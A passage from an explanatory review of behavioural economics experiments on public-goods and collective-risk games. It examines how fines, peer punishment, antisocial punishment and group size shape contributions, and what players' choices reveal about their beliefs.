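A fine's effect also depends on which contributions it applies to. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues fined only contributions of zero, so players could avoid the fine by giving 1 unit, and most choices ended up at that amount. A rule that fines other amounts leads free riders to choose a different contribution.

The contribution a player must make to avoid peer punishment can rise with the group's average, because players judge one another against it. Suppose four players give 5, 10, 15 and 20 units. The player who gives 10 is 3.3 units below the average of the other three. If punishment then leads the lowest player to give 15, the average of the others rises to 16.7, and the player who still gives 10 is 6.7 units below it. She can now expect more punishment for the same contribution. Judging players against the average can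 raise contributions in this way until everyone gives the maximum.

### Fixed and changing groups

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they could not. Forty stayed in fixed groups of four. The other 72 joined a new group every round and had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again. Everyone received 20 units per round.

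| | Fixed groups, no punishment | Fixed groups, punishment | New groups, no punishment | New groups, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Average contribution, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Most common choice, last round | 0 (53%) | 20 (82.5%) | 0 (75%) | 15 (14%) |

In the fixed groups, most players who would have given nothing in the last round gave everything when others could punish them. The group averages and spreads imply that at most one of the 40 players gave nothing in the last round with punishment, compared with 21 without it. In one group, though, the average of 10.5 units and the large spread mean that two members gave all 20 units and the other two gave at most 2 each.

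The threat of punishment was large enough to change a selfish player's choice. In the fixed groups, players who gave 14 to 20 units less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which reduced their earnings for that round by 68 percent. If the other three players give 17 units each, a player who gives nothing earns 40.4 units before punishment and about 13 after it. If she also gives 17, she earns 30.2.

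Players seem to have expected this. Contributions jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, before anyone had used it. All six fixed groups that began without punishment gave more in that round than at the start of the experiment.

Punishment also raised contributions in the changing groups, but the amounts were scattered over the whole range, with no typical contribution. In the fixed groups, where punishment led nearly everyone to contribute the full amount, 57 percent of contributions were within 2 units of the others' average, compared with 26 percent in the changing groups. Fehr and Gächter explain the scatter by the lack of a shared history: people who meet new partners every round have no common experience from which to form a standard.

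### How much free riding others tolerate

*The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (2008) varied both the cost of punishing and the loss it caused. Cooperation lasted only when punishing cost little and caused a large loss. The effect of punishment on cooperation could be reduced to a single quantity, the level of free riding that went unpunished.

Under peer punishment, a player who cares only about money can give the smallest amount that the others will leave unpunished, much as she can give 1 unit when only zeros are fined. If the members of her group overlook a shortfall of 5 units, she can give 5 units less than they do. If punishing becomes more expensive and people start to overlook larger shortfalls, she can give even less.

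In an experiment at Chapman University, each unit that a player spent on punishment took 50 units from the target, compared with about three in most experiments. The 96 students played six rounds of the linear game, never met the same person twice, and began with a balance of 1,500 or 2,000 units to absorb their losses.

Average contributions rose from 14 of 20 units in the first round to more than 19 in the last two. More than a third of the students gave 10 units or less in the first round, and only 2 percent did so in the last. In the first round, even full contributors received an average of 0.51 punishment points, which cost them about 25 units, more than the 20 they had been given for the round. Students who gave 10 units or less lost about 120.

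Over the six rounds, participants lost an average of 460 units each, whereas they would have gained 120 each if nobody had contributed or punished. Weaker punishment can also cost more than it brings in. In *The economics of altruistic punishment*, earnings were lowest in the treatments where punishment sustained cooperation.

### Groups that settle below the maximum

Punishing by a relative standard, such as the group average, doesn't necessarily raise contributions to the maximum. If everyone gives 12 units, nobody is below the average, so a member who wants the others to give more has to punish people who give as much as she does.

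In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl had groups of three play ten rounds of a linear game with a return of 0.5. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the recipient 3. When all members had 20 units and the same return, contributions averaged 4.2 units without punishment and 16.2 with it.

That second average combines two kinds of group. In five of the 11 groups with punishment, all three members gave everything in at least half of the rounds. Including groups with unequal members, 17 of 43 groups did so. Contributions in the remaining groups were lower but did not decline.

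Whether groups reached full contribution or settled lower depended partly on which contributions they punished. In groups of equal members that reached full contribution, punishment reduced a player's payoff by an estimated 1.74 units for each unit she held back, while keeping that unit gained her only 0.5. Groups that settled lower punished the same shortfall from the maximum less heavily.

Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 students who had not played the game what a fair contribution would be. For groups of equal members, 59 percent said that everyone should give the maximum. When the question specified that one member gave less, 74 percent of the answers were that the other two should give the same as she did, and only 13 percent were that they should still give the maximum. Many people therefore seem to regard full contribution as the ideal but matching as fair when somebody gives less.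 In a group of such people, a free rider who starts to contribute will probably end up giving about as much as the others already do.

Groups with unequal members enforced different shares. In one treatment, one member received 40 units and the other two received 20 each. When the richer member could contribute all 40, she gave 28.3 on average and the others gave 15.4, roughly in proportion to what they had. When contributions were capped at 20 for everyone, she gave 15.3 and they gave 15.7. Punishment followed the same pattern, so players will pay to enforce other norms besides an equal split.

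In another treatment, all three members had 20 units, but one got a return of 0.75 from each unit in the fund and the others got 0.5. The member with the higher return punished the others as if everyone should give the same, while they punished her as if she should give twice as much as they did, which would have equalised their earnings. Contributions were lower than in the groups of equals because a contribution that one player considered fair was too low for another.

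### Penalising only the lowest contributor

A central rule can also use a standard that depends on what others contribute. Andreoni and Gee studied a "hired gun" mechanism that fines only the lowest contributor, by just enough that she would have preferred to be second lowest. They found that it raised contributions.

Suppose four players in a linear game with 20 units each and a return of 0.4 give 5, 8, 12 and 20 units. The lowest contributor would have to give 9 to pass the next player, at a cost of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 units, so a fine on the lowest contributor of more than 2.4 makes this worthwhile. The player who gave 8 is now the lowest and has the same reason to give more. If all four give 10, nobody is lowest, so the mechanism also needs a small penalty for ties below the maximum. Each player could escape that penalty by giving 11, at a cost of 0.6 units. Contributions stop changing only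 when all four players give 20, and then nobody pays a fine.

The same rule would work badly in the Wenzhou game. A player who gave 1 unit while the others gave 2 would face the fine as the lowest contributor, so giving 1 unit would no longer be safe. If every player gave 2 units in all ten rounds, a group of five would collect 100 units for a target of 50, and nobody would have any savings left to protect. A fine on zeros suits that game because giving 1 unit per round is enough both to avoid the fine and, if everyone does it, to reach the target.

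In a linear game, the closest counterpart to the fine for contributing nothing would be a minimum contribution well below the maximum. It gives self-interested players a reason to contribute the minimum, and gives nobody above it a financial reason to contribute less, because each unit earns the group the same return however much the others give. Conditional cooperators should even give more, since the lowest contributions have risen. If players above the minimum did cut their contributions, it would have to be because their idea of a sufficient amount, or their wish to give, had changed. In the collective-risk game, they could make the same cut simply because the fund needed less.

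Central incentives can also weaken peer punishment. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier combined peer punishment with a monetary incentive to contribute. Players punished free riders less harshly when the incentive was in place, and average contributions were no higher than without it. The incentive should have made free riding less attractive, but the weaker punishment offset this effect. Jiang and colleagues suspect a different kind of crowding out, in which a fine discourages the most generous players from giving.

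Punishing a whole group because one member free rides works even worse. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, found that such sanctions were ineffective overall and that most participants considered them unfair.

### When players punish the most generous

Players can also punish peers who give a lot. Across 16 cities, the share of punishment that was "antisocial" in this way ranged from 6 percent in Melbourne to 48 percent in Muscat (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). If generous players expect such punishment, they have a reason to give less than the maximum, so altruistic contributions could fall regardless of the group's needs.

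Most experiments use groups of four, in which it is hard to distinguish punishment of a high contributor from punishment of the highest one. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues therefore used groups of 12 in *Justine Effect* (2014). Their 118 participants received 20 Czech crowns per round and played six rounds with punishment and six without, in newly mixed groups each time. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 11.0 crowns in the first round to 3.0 in the last. With punishment, they rose slightly, from 11.1 to 12.4.

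Overall, the less people gave, the more punishment they received. Among the top quarter of contributors, the relation ran the other way:

| Contribution in that round | Average penalty marks received |
|---|---|
| Between the group's median and its highest | 0.16 |
| The highest in the group | 0.31 |
| Highest by a wide margin | 0.47 |

In a group of 12, players would have attracted the least punishment by being the third- or fourth-highest contributor.

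These amounts are small, however. Players handed out an average of 1.64 marks each per round, so the highest contributors received about a fifth of the typical amount. Players who gave very little could expect far more punishment than those who gave everything. Kuběna and colleagues show who received the punishment, but not that the most generous players gave less after receiving it. Their results establish only a weak motive for avoiding the maximum contribution.

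This punishment came mostly from free riders and low contributors. Kuběna and colleagues classified 25 players as malicious because they punished both unfairly and excessively, and 15 of these punished the highest contributor at least once. Malicious players also punished low contributors in many rounds, so it is unclear whether they were targeting generosity.

*New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment* (Cheung, 2012) gives some reason to doubt it. In the experiment, 123 participants played once in groups of three and could contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6 points. Each then stated how many punishment points they would assign to the other two players for all ten possible pairs of contributions, which showed how the same person would treat more and less generous players. Low contributors who punished antisocially seldom punished only the higher contributors,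 and they expected others to punish them. Some may have been retaliating in advance, but Cheung did not measure their motives.

The two experiments differ in group size, in the choices available and in whether people responded to real or hypothetical contributions, so they do not directly contradict each other. Both make it unlikely that many players punished generosity for its own sake. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, above-average contributors also received some punishment, though much less than below-average ones, and 82.5 percent of players still gave everything by the end. Most players can evidently come to give the maximum despite a modest amount of antisocial punishment.

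### Sanctions in a collective-risk game

Most of the evidence on peer punishment comes from linear games. *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change* (Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues, 2022) added punishment to a collective-risk game, with students from Germany and Russia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player received 60 tokens per round and could put up to 50 into a common fund. In half of the treatments, players could spend the other 10 on reducing one another's savings. In the rest, those 10 went straight into their own savings.

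The risk of loss in this game fell gradually as the group contributed more. A group that collected 2,100 tokens was certain to avoid the loss, and a group that collected half as much had a 50 percent chance of avoiding it. If the loss occurred, every member lost three quarters of her savings. To reach 2,100 tokens with equal contributions, each player had to give 35 tokens per round.

A self-interested player should give nothing. Each token added to the fund raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 1 in 2,100. She has at most 600 tokens in savings, three quarters of them at stake, so contributing a token brings her an expected gain of at most about 0.21 tokens. If she keeps the token, she still has a quarter of it even if the loss occurs. The group as a whole earns most by collecting about 1,450 tokens, which gives it a 69 percent chance of avoiding the loss. That is about 24 tokens per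 player per round, well below the equal share needed for full safety.

Without sanctions, 34 percent of groups collected more than this amount. With sanctions, 86 percent did, but only seven of the 64 groups reached full safety. Players also earned less with sanctions. Peer punishment thus pushed most groups past the point where another token still paid for itself, which the fine on zeros in Wenzhou hardly did. Grimalda and colleagues interpret the high contributions as a strong wish for protection. Spotting someone who gave less than the others may also have been easier for players than working out how much the group should give.

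In groups whose members all came from the same country, sanctions clearly raised contributions among Germans, while the rise among Russians was smaller and might have been due to chance. Germans spent more than Russians on sanctioning players who gave less than the group's median, and less on sanctioning the others. Losing a token to sanctions also raised Germans' next contribution by more than it raised Russians'.

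Antisocial sanctions and weaker punishment of low contributors could each have held down giving in the Russian groups, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Average contributions also do not show whether the most generous players were the ones who held back.

In groups of three Germans and three Russians, sanctions clearly raised contributions. With sanctions available, the Russian members gave as much as the Germans and about 20 percent more than Russians in all-Russian groups. The results were similar when players did not know that the others came from another country, so national stereotypes were probably not the reason. The Russian members also shifted towards punishing low contributors. Players of the same nationality, under the same formal rule, therefore faced a different pattern of punishment depending on who else was in the group.

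A small amount of punishment produced these results. Players spent 7 percent of the tokens available for sanctions, and in 70 percent of cases they did not sanction. On average, a player who lost a token to sanctions gave 0.42 tokens more in the next round. Sanctioning rose sharply in the last round, when it could no longer influence contributions and nobody could retaliate.

### How far the effect varies

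These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them two at a time cannot show which differences matter. To address this, Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the return on contributions, and the cost and impact of punishment. They ran each combination with and without peer punishment.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the available money in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. The rise was much smaller than in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, partly because these online players gave so much to begin with. But punishment also closed a smaller share of the gap to full contribution, about a quarter compared with about three quarters in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

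Earnings varied far more. Alsobay and colleagues measured them on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second wave, the average fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance. In the first wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80 in the most favourable settings and lowered them from 0.78 to 0.44 in the least favourable.

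The extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the highest and lowest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high and too low. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that differences between settings account for a little over a third of the variation in punishment's effect, and chance for the rest. But the second wave used new settings, each repeated 8 to 12 times, and the effects still ranged widely, from a rise (0.63 to 0.81) to a fall (0.72 to 0.40). Experimenters who test a single set of rules can therefore easily get a result that reverses under another set.

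Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment affected earnings. The next best predictors were, in order, whether players' money started in the common fund or in their own accounts, and whether they could contribute any amount or had to give all or nothing. The number of rounds, the visibility of other players' earnings and the option to reward others also helped predict this effect. Many of these features interacted. For example, whether players could communicate influenced how much the effect of punishment improved in longer games.

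Whether players can give any amount or must give all or nothing affects how much deterred free riders give. In an all-or-nothing game, anyone who stops free riding has to give everything, so an average contribution of 80 percent means that players gave everything in 80 percent of their choices. If players can give any amount, the same average could come from a group in which everyone gives 16 of 20 units.

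## How group size changes the mix

Group size was one of the 14 features that Alsobay and colleagues varied. In a larger group, each person's contribution makes up less of the total, and more people might contribute too little or make up for others. In many linear games, a larger group also changes the return on each unit in the fund. Jiang and colleagues avoided this last problem in Wenzhou by raising the target in proportion to group size, which kept the fair share the same.

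### Groups of two, five and ten

| | Pairs | Groups of five | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without a fine (units, out of 10 needed) | 7.58 | 4.79 | 4.03 |
| Share of zeros minus share of twos (percentage points) | 24 | 52 | 60 |
| Average contribution with a certain fine | 10.00 | 10.15 | 10.25 |
| Share of twos minus share of zeros (percentage points) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

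The second and fourth rows follow from the averages, because a group's average contribution depends only on the difference between its shares of altruistic and selfish acts.

Without a fine, players gave less in larger groups, and most of the drop came between groups of two and groups of five. The averages for groups of five and groups of ten differ by only 0.77 units, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.29, so that difference could be due to chance.

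A fine that was certain to be imposed removed nearly all of the effect of group size. It raised the average contribution by 2.4 units in pairs, 5.4 in groups of five and 6.2 in groups of ten, so the increase was largest where players had been giving least. The remaining differences between group sizes are at most a quarter of a unit, about as large as the standard errors. Jiang and colleagues also found that, at every group size, contributions of zero or two became rarer as the fine became more likely.

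### What 87 percent means in groups of ten

In groups of ten with a certain fine, Jiang and colleagues report that 87 percent gave the fair share. If this figure counts choices, the remaining 13 percent were zeros and twos, and the average group total of 10.25 units implies that twos were 2.5 points more common. That makes 7.75 percent twos and 5.25 percent zeros. For 40 players making ten choices each, this means 348 ones, 31 twos and 21 zeros.

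On this reading, each group of ten had about five zero contributions, although a player who gave nothing lost 3.1 units and saved only 1. Generous players made up for the zeros and gave ten units more than the four groups needed.

The figure may instead count players, which better fits the few zeros in groups of five. In that case, about five of the 40 players gave something other than 10 units, and they averaged 12 each. The distinction matters because, if the figure counts choices, altruistic acts were about three times as common in groups of ten as in groups of five, where they made up 2.5 percent.

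### Whether larger groups need a more certain fine

Larger groups contributed less per person and missed the target more often at every punishment risk below 1. Groups of ten avoided failure completely only when the fine was certain. Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger groups need a higher risk of punishment.

The fine's cost to an individual cannot explain this, because giving 0 is no longer profitable once the risk of punishment reaches about 0.3 in all three group sizes.

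Larger groups can fail more often even if their members behave the same way as those of smaller groups. Suppose each choice has the same small chance of being a zero and is otherwise a one, so that a single zero makes the group miss its target. The table shows how often groups would miss it if 1 percent or 4.5 percent of choices were zeros, as in groups of five at punishment risks of 1 and 0.8, respectively.

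| Share of choices that are zeros | Pairs fail | Groups of five fail | Groups of ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 4.5% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

A pair makes 20 choices in a game and a group of ten makes 100, so the larger group has more chances for someone to give 0. For the group to succeed as often as a pair, its members must give 0 less often, or a few of them must give 2 when the group falls behind. A higher failure rate in larger groups is therefore weak evidence that their members are more selfish, and their lower average contributions are better evidence.

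Jiang and colleagues tested only 16 groups of ten across four punishment risks, including zero, which leaves four groups for each risk if they were divided evenly. The reported average of 4.025 without a fine is consistent with this, since it equals 161 units divided by 40 players. Four successes out of four could be chance, because even if half of all such groups would fail, four groups would all succeed one time in 16.

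### Why a player might give less in a larger group

One possible reason is that a player's contribution is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. Suppose a group needs a total of 1 unit per member in the last round, there is no fine, and the loss probability is 0.5. A player has 11 units left and thinks each of the others is equally likely to give 0, 1 or 2. Her unit decides the outcome if the others together give exactly one unit less than the group needs.

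| | Pairs | Groups of five | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that her unit is decisive | 33% | 23% | 16% |
| Average gain from giving 1 instead of 0 (units) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Giving is still barely worthwhile in a group of ten, so a small change in her expectations of the others would change her mind. If a fine is certain, contributing nothing costs more than 3 units in a group of any size, which outweighs these differences. This may be why group size mattered so little when punishment was certain.

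Another explanation is that free riding is easier to hide in a larger group. In their 2016 preprint, Jiang and colleagues present their result as confirming this argument, which comes from Olson's theory of how group size affects the ability to provide a shared good. Their experiment is not a good test of it, because after each round the screen showed everyone how many members had given nothing, whatever the group's size. In a pair, each player could also work out exactly what the other had given, whereas players in groups of five and ten did not know who had given nothing.

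Players could therefore identify a free rider in groups of two, but not in groups of five or ten. Contributions fell most between groups of two and five, which fits Olson's argument. But the computer could still fine free riders whom the other players couldn't identify.

Larger groups also have more trouble deciding who should make up a shortfall. If one member of a pair never contributes, the other would have to spend all 20 of his units to reach the target, so he has no reason to try. With one such member in a group of five, the others would have to give an average of 12.5 units each, and in a group of ten only 11.1. But each of those nine can hope that the other eight will make up the difference.

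### Pairs and groups of twenty

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the bystander effect via decreasing group size*, attribute the failure of large groups to the bystander effect, the tendency to help less when more people are present. Their experiment, also at Wenzhou University, used the same 20 units, three choices and ten rounds as the experiment with fines, with a loss probability of 0.5 and no fines. Half of the 40 pairs reached their target, but none of the four groups of 20 did.

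The most common choice was 1 in pairs, at 42.4 percent, and 0 in groups of 20, at 59.5 percent. Players gave about 8.8 units on average in pairs and 5.4 in groups of 20, from which the rest of the mix follows:

| Contribution | Pairs | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 27% |
| 2 | 23% | 13% |

Larger groups had fewer fair-share and altruistic acts and more selfish ones. A more likely fine instead shifts choices from both selfish and altruistic acts to fair-share ones. Altruistic acts became rarer in both cases, but in the large groups they declined while the groups were far short of the target and each one would have helped.

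Four groups of 20 are too few to measure these shares precisely. The paper reports 80 participants, but 40 pairs and four groups of 20 contain 160 people, so 80 may be the number for each group size. The groups of 20 gave more per person than the groups of ten in the experiment with fines, which averaged 4.03 units in sessions without a fine, so contributions do not seem to fall steadily with every added player.

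Jiang and colleagues also sorted the players in the 2021 experiment into free riders, cooperators and altruists, in two ways. When they compared each player's contributions with the fair share, the proportion of free riders was higher in groups of 20, and the other two types were rarer. When they used a computer to cluster players by how their contributions compared with one another's, the proportion of free riders was similar in large and small groups. The second method doesn't show the change because a player's type depends on what the other players gave. In groups of 20, the players classed as altruists by this method gave only about the fair share in the early and middle rounds.

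In these large groups, giving rose after the middle of the game and then dropped sharply in the last two rounds. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to generous players becoming bystanders once the target seemed out of reach. They may be right, but players who care only about their own money would also stop giving at that point, because no contribution could then save the group, so the drop is not specific evidence for the bystander explanation.

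The computer simulation has a similar problem. Each simulated player had a fixed plan for all ten rounds and could copy the plan of someone who had earned more. The proportion of failing groups rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 as group size went from five to seven, and average contributions almost halved between 17 and 19 players. But players with fixed plans cannot react to others during the game, so they cannot become bystanders partway through. The result suggests instead that contributing pays less in a large group because one plan has less influence on the outcome. The comparison of choices also used a loss probability of 0.9 in the simulation but 0.5 in the experiment.

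### Six players, eighteen players and six representatives

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) compared groups of six and 18 people in a collective-risk game with a 90 percent loss probability. Each player had 40 euros, and the fair share was 20. In a third treatment, 18 people formed six "countries" of three, and one representative from each decided how much of the country's 120 euros to contribute. Each treatment had 15 groups, and every group played three games in a row.

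The table shows the number of groups, out of 15, in which players who gave at least their fair share made up for those who gave less.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 18 players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

In groups of six, fair players gave more when selfish players left a larger shortfall, at least from the second game onwards. Groups of 18 showed no such relation. Selfish players in these larger groups also gave less on average than those in groups of six, so fair players had to make up more for each selfish player. The differences in success between the treatments in the third game were not statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected with 15 groups per treatment.

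Having representatives decide helps to separate the effect of the number of people affected from the effect of the number who decide. In the last two games, six people deciding for 18 covered the shortfall more often than 18 people deciding for themselves, which suggests that it is easier to make up for free riders when few people have to coordinate.

Having representatives also increased the share of selfish players, which was highest in this treatment although only six people were deciding. In the first game, the computer picked the representatives at random, and they gave less than six players who decided only for themselves. The other members of their country were watching, which may have made the representatives more competitive. Voters then tended to re-elect representatives who had given less in the first game, and in 34 of 42 cases a re-elected selfish representative stayed selfish.

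### Group size and the return on each unit

When the group in a linear game grows, the experimenter can hold constant either each player's return or the group's total return, but not both. If each player gets back 0.4 for every unit in the fund, a unit produces 1.6 units for a group of four and 16 for a group of 40. If the total stays at 1.6, each of the 40 players gets back only 0.04. Keeping the individual return constant makes cooperation far more valuable to the group, and keeping the total constant makes it cost the individual more, so neither method changes group size alone.

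In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) tried both methods with 820 online participants, who each had 20 tokens and made one decision.

| Players | Return per unit to each player | Cost of giving all 20 | Gain to each player if all give 20 instead of 0 | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 12 | 11.0 |
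| 40 | 0.04 | 19.2 | 12 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 12 | 140 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 12 | 300 | 13.2 |

Only the groups of 20 with a return per unit of 0.08 gave significantly less than the groups of four. Their members also expected others to give less, an average of 9.6 tokens compared with 11.5 in groups of four. When the return stayed at 0.4, group size made no clear difference, even though full cooperation would have earned each member of a group of 40 an extra 300 tokens.

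Oddly, groups of 40 gave about as much as groups of four when contributing was most expensive. Wu and colleagues suspect that less cooperative participants were more likely to abandon the task in the largest groups, but they have no data on this. The stakes were also small, since each token added only a 0.05 percent chance of winning two dollars.

These averages could hide changes in the mix. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) found such a change in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*. Students at a summer camp at Xiamen University played a linear game in groups of 10 or 100, in person in 2019 and online in 2020, with 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.3 in both group sizes. Average contributions over eight rounds did not differ significantly between the two sizes in either year. But the small groups had more free riders and the large groups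 had more altruists, the opposite of what the bystander account would predict.

A statistical model of how choices developed over the rounds complicates this result. Li and colleagues distinguish free riders from a narrower class of strong free riders. For the 2019 players, the model's long-run estimates are:

| | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 69% | 63% |
| Strong free riders | 23% | 30% |
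| Altruists | 9% | 18% |

Large groups had fewer free riders overall than small groups, but more strong free riders and about twice as many altruists. Because both extremes grew, the average contribution can stay the same.

The return on each unit may explain the altruists. Giving all 20 tokens cost a player 14 in either group, because 6 came back to her. The other nine members of a small group gained 54 tokens in total, while the other 99 members of a large group gained 594. Someone who wants to help others can therefore help them far more in the large group at the same cost. A larger group doesn't have this advantage in the collective-risk game, because the target grows in proportion to the number of players, and units beyond it are worth nothing.

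Li and colleagues suggest that players may also have expected more free riding in one group size than in the other and given more in response, but the researchers did not ask players about their expectations. Earlier work on the effect of group size is inconclusive. Li and colleagues cite Isaac, Walker and Williams, who found higher contributions in groups of 100 than in groups of 10 at the same return of 0.3, though their participants earned course credit instead of money. A meta-analysis of 27 linear experiments found no significant effect of group size.

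### Peer punishment in larger groups

When players must do the punishing themselves, a larger group has more potential punishers, but each can leave it to someone else. Carpenter (2006), in *Punishing free-riders*, tested which effect is stronger with 735 participants in groups of five or ten, reshuffled after every round. In some sessions, players could see and punish everyone else in the group, while in others they could see and punish only half of them or a single person.

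Groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of five. When players could monitor at least half of the others, contributions in groups of ten rose to nearly 100 percent of the available money by the end, while groups of five stayed roughly at their starting level. Each person in the larger groups spent about 2.5 units less on punishment, after allowing for the amount of free riding. Players did leave some of the punishing to others, but the larger groups had enough players to keep free riders in check.

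Some of this success comes from the experiment's rules. Carpenter kept each player's return per contributed unit the same in both group sizes, so a unit produced twice as much in total for a group of ten as for a group of five. Each punishment point also removed a tenth of the recipient's earnings, which took more from players in larger groups because they earn more. If everyone contributes all 20 units at a return of 0.75, each player earns 75 units in a group of five and 150 in a group of ten, so one point removes 7.5 units in the smaller group and 15 in the larger.

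The number of people who could see a free rider mattered more than group size. Monitoring half the group worked almost as well as monitoring everyone, but when each player could see and punish only one other person, contributions were no higher than without punishment. This is stronger evidence than the Wenzhou experiment for Olson's argument about noticing free riders.

Punishers in a very large group also have to avoid all choosing the same targets. If 30 contributors in a group of 40 each give one punishment point to a randomly chosen free rider, the ten free riders receive three points on average, but almost one in five gets at most one. In experiments at Zhejiang University, where each punishment point took three tokens from the recipient, the effect of punishment depended on the return per unit contributed. In the last of ten rounds, the option to punish raised contributions by 10.6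 tokens in groups of four and by 9.2 in groups of 40 with the same return of 0.4. In groups of 40 with a return of 0.04, it raised them by 3.2 tokens.

In their second study, Wu and colleagues kept the group's return at 1.6 and let 1,132 people choose between giving all 20 tokens and giving none. They conclude that punishment promotes cooperation regardless of group size. Their regression implies that the threat of punishment raised the share of contributors from about 66 to 84 percent in groups of four, but only from 63 to 71 percent in groups of 20 and from 66 to 73 percent in groups of 40. The weaker effect in large groups could be due to chance, but the results are too close to statistical significance to conclude that group size makes no difference.

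## What the shift says about players' beliefs

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why maximal contributions fell as fines became more likely. In the 2016 preprint, they suggest that players may have realised that 1 unit was enough both to avoid the fine and to reach the target. In the 2023 article, they suggest that the most generous players may have come to expect the group to succeed without their extra units.

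Jiang and colleagues recorded very few of the players' beliefs. They did not ask players what they expected the others to give, or whether they thought the group would reach its target. They inferred these beliefs from the players' choices, but players could have made the same choices for other reasons.

### When one unit is enough

A player who stops giving 2 is relying on the others to give their share. How confident she needs to be in them depends on how much she would lose if they didn't.

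Suppose a group of five needs exactly 5 more units in the last round, the loss probability is 0.5, and a player has 11 units left. If the other four each give 1, her giving 2 instead of 1 wastes a unit. If exactly one of them gives 0, her second unit lets the group reach the target. She then keeps 9 units for certain instead of having an even chance of keeping 10, a gain of 4 units on average. If she expects each of the others to give either 0 or 1, she should give 1 rather than 2 once she thinks each has more than about a 94 percent chance of giving 1.

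In the groups of five, about 78 percent of choices were above zero at a punishment risk of 0.6, and about 95 percent at 0.8. A player with accurate expectations therefore had good reason to keep giving 2 in a close last round at the lower risk, and slightly more reason to give 1 than 2 at the higher risk. This fits the idea that generous players gave less because they trusted the others more. Giving 1 is less risky in earlier rounds than in this calculation, because a player can see what happens and make up a shortfall later.

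Players had good information for judging this. The screen showed them the shortfall, and they could work out the whole mix of contributions from each round's total and number of zeros. If a group of five collected 5 units and one member gave 0, the other four gave 5 between them, so one must have given 2.

This makes it unlikely that groups fell slightly short because their members thought they were on course. More likely, each member hoped somebody else would add the missing unit. If so, players can know that the equal share is no longer enough and still give only that.

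Jiang and colleagues support their reading with the steady giving in successful groups. A group that just reaches its target has to average 1 unit per player per round, so only the steadiness is informative, and a steady average could also come from a stable mixture of contributions of 0, 1 and 2 units.

### Three descriptions of the same amount

One unit was the smallest contribution that avoided a fine, each player's equal share of the target, and the middle option on the screen. A player could have chosen it for any of these reasons, and the number of players who chose it doesn't show which.

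The middle position of 1 cannot explain the shift by itself, because 1 was in the middle at every punishment risk. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, fewer players chose the middle amount when they did not know which round would be the last, so its position was not enough to keep them there. But the middle position may still influence which amount players choose once something else has put them off 0 or 2.

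The equal share did not change with the punishment risk either, but players' confidence that the others would give it may have. Of the three, only the fine had a direct effect on earnings that grew with the punishment risk, and it gives players a reason to stop contributing 0 but not to stop contributing 2.

### Other explanations

Four other explanations could account for some or all of the fall in zeros and twos, and they involve different beliefs.

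One possible explanation is that groups fell behind less often. A player who gives 2 only when the group is behind could switch to 1 without learning anything about that amount, since she would still be following the same rule. Jiang and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, but this explanation would apply only to groups near their target.

Another possibility is that players who had been mixing zeros and twos evened out their contributions to reduce their fines. They would only need to believe that a fine was likely enough to matter, whatever they thought of the other players.

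Players may also have taken the fine as a sign of what was acceptable. If players are fined for contributing 0 but not 1, a player may conclude that 1 is all anyone can reasonably ask of her. This could reduce zeros even when the risk of a fine is too low to make them unprofitable, and the share of zeros was much lower at a punishment risk of 0.2 than without a fine. It could also lead generous players to give less, whatever the group needed. In Mekvabishvili's linear game, however, contributions dropped when he removed the fines, so any sense of obligation the fines created there did not last.

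Finally, players may have copied one another. As the fine pushed some players from 0 to 1, others would have seen more of the group giving 1 and done the same, without working out why it was a good choice. Copying cannot explain choices in the first round, when there was no one to copy, so if imitation matters, the share of players giving 1 should grow over the game. Players who worked out from the rules that 1 was a good choice could give it from the start. Jiang and colleagues do not report the three shares round by round.

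### Setting the fine and the equal share apart

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by making the smallest amount free of a fine, the middle option and the equal share three different amounts. Each player could start with 60 units and give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in each of ten rounds, with a target of 30 units per member and a fine that still applies only to zeros. The three amounts would then be 1, 2 and 3, respectively. At a loss probability of 0.5 and without a fine, a group that gives equal shares and a group that gives nothing would both average 30 units per player, so their payoffs would be equal, as they were in Wenzhou.

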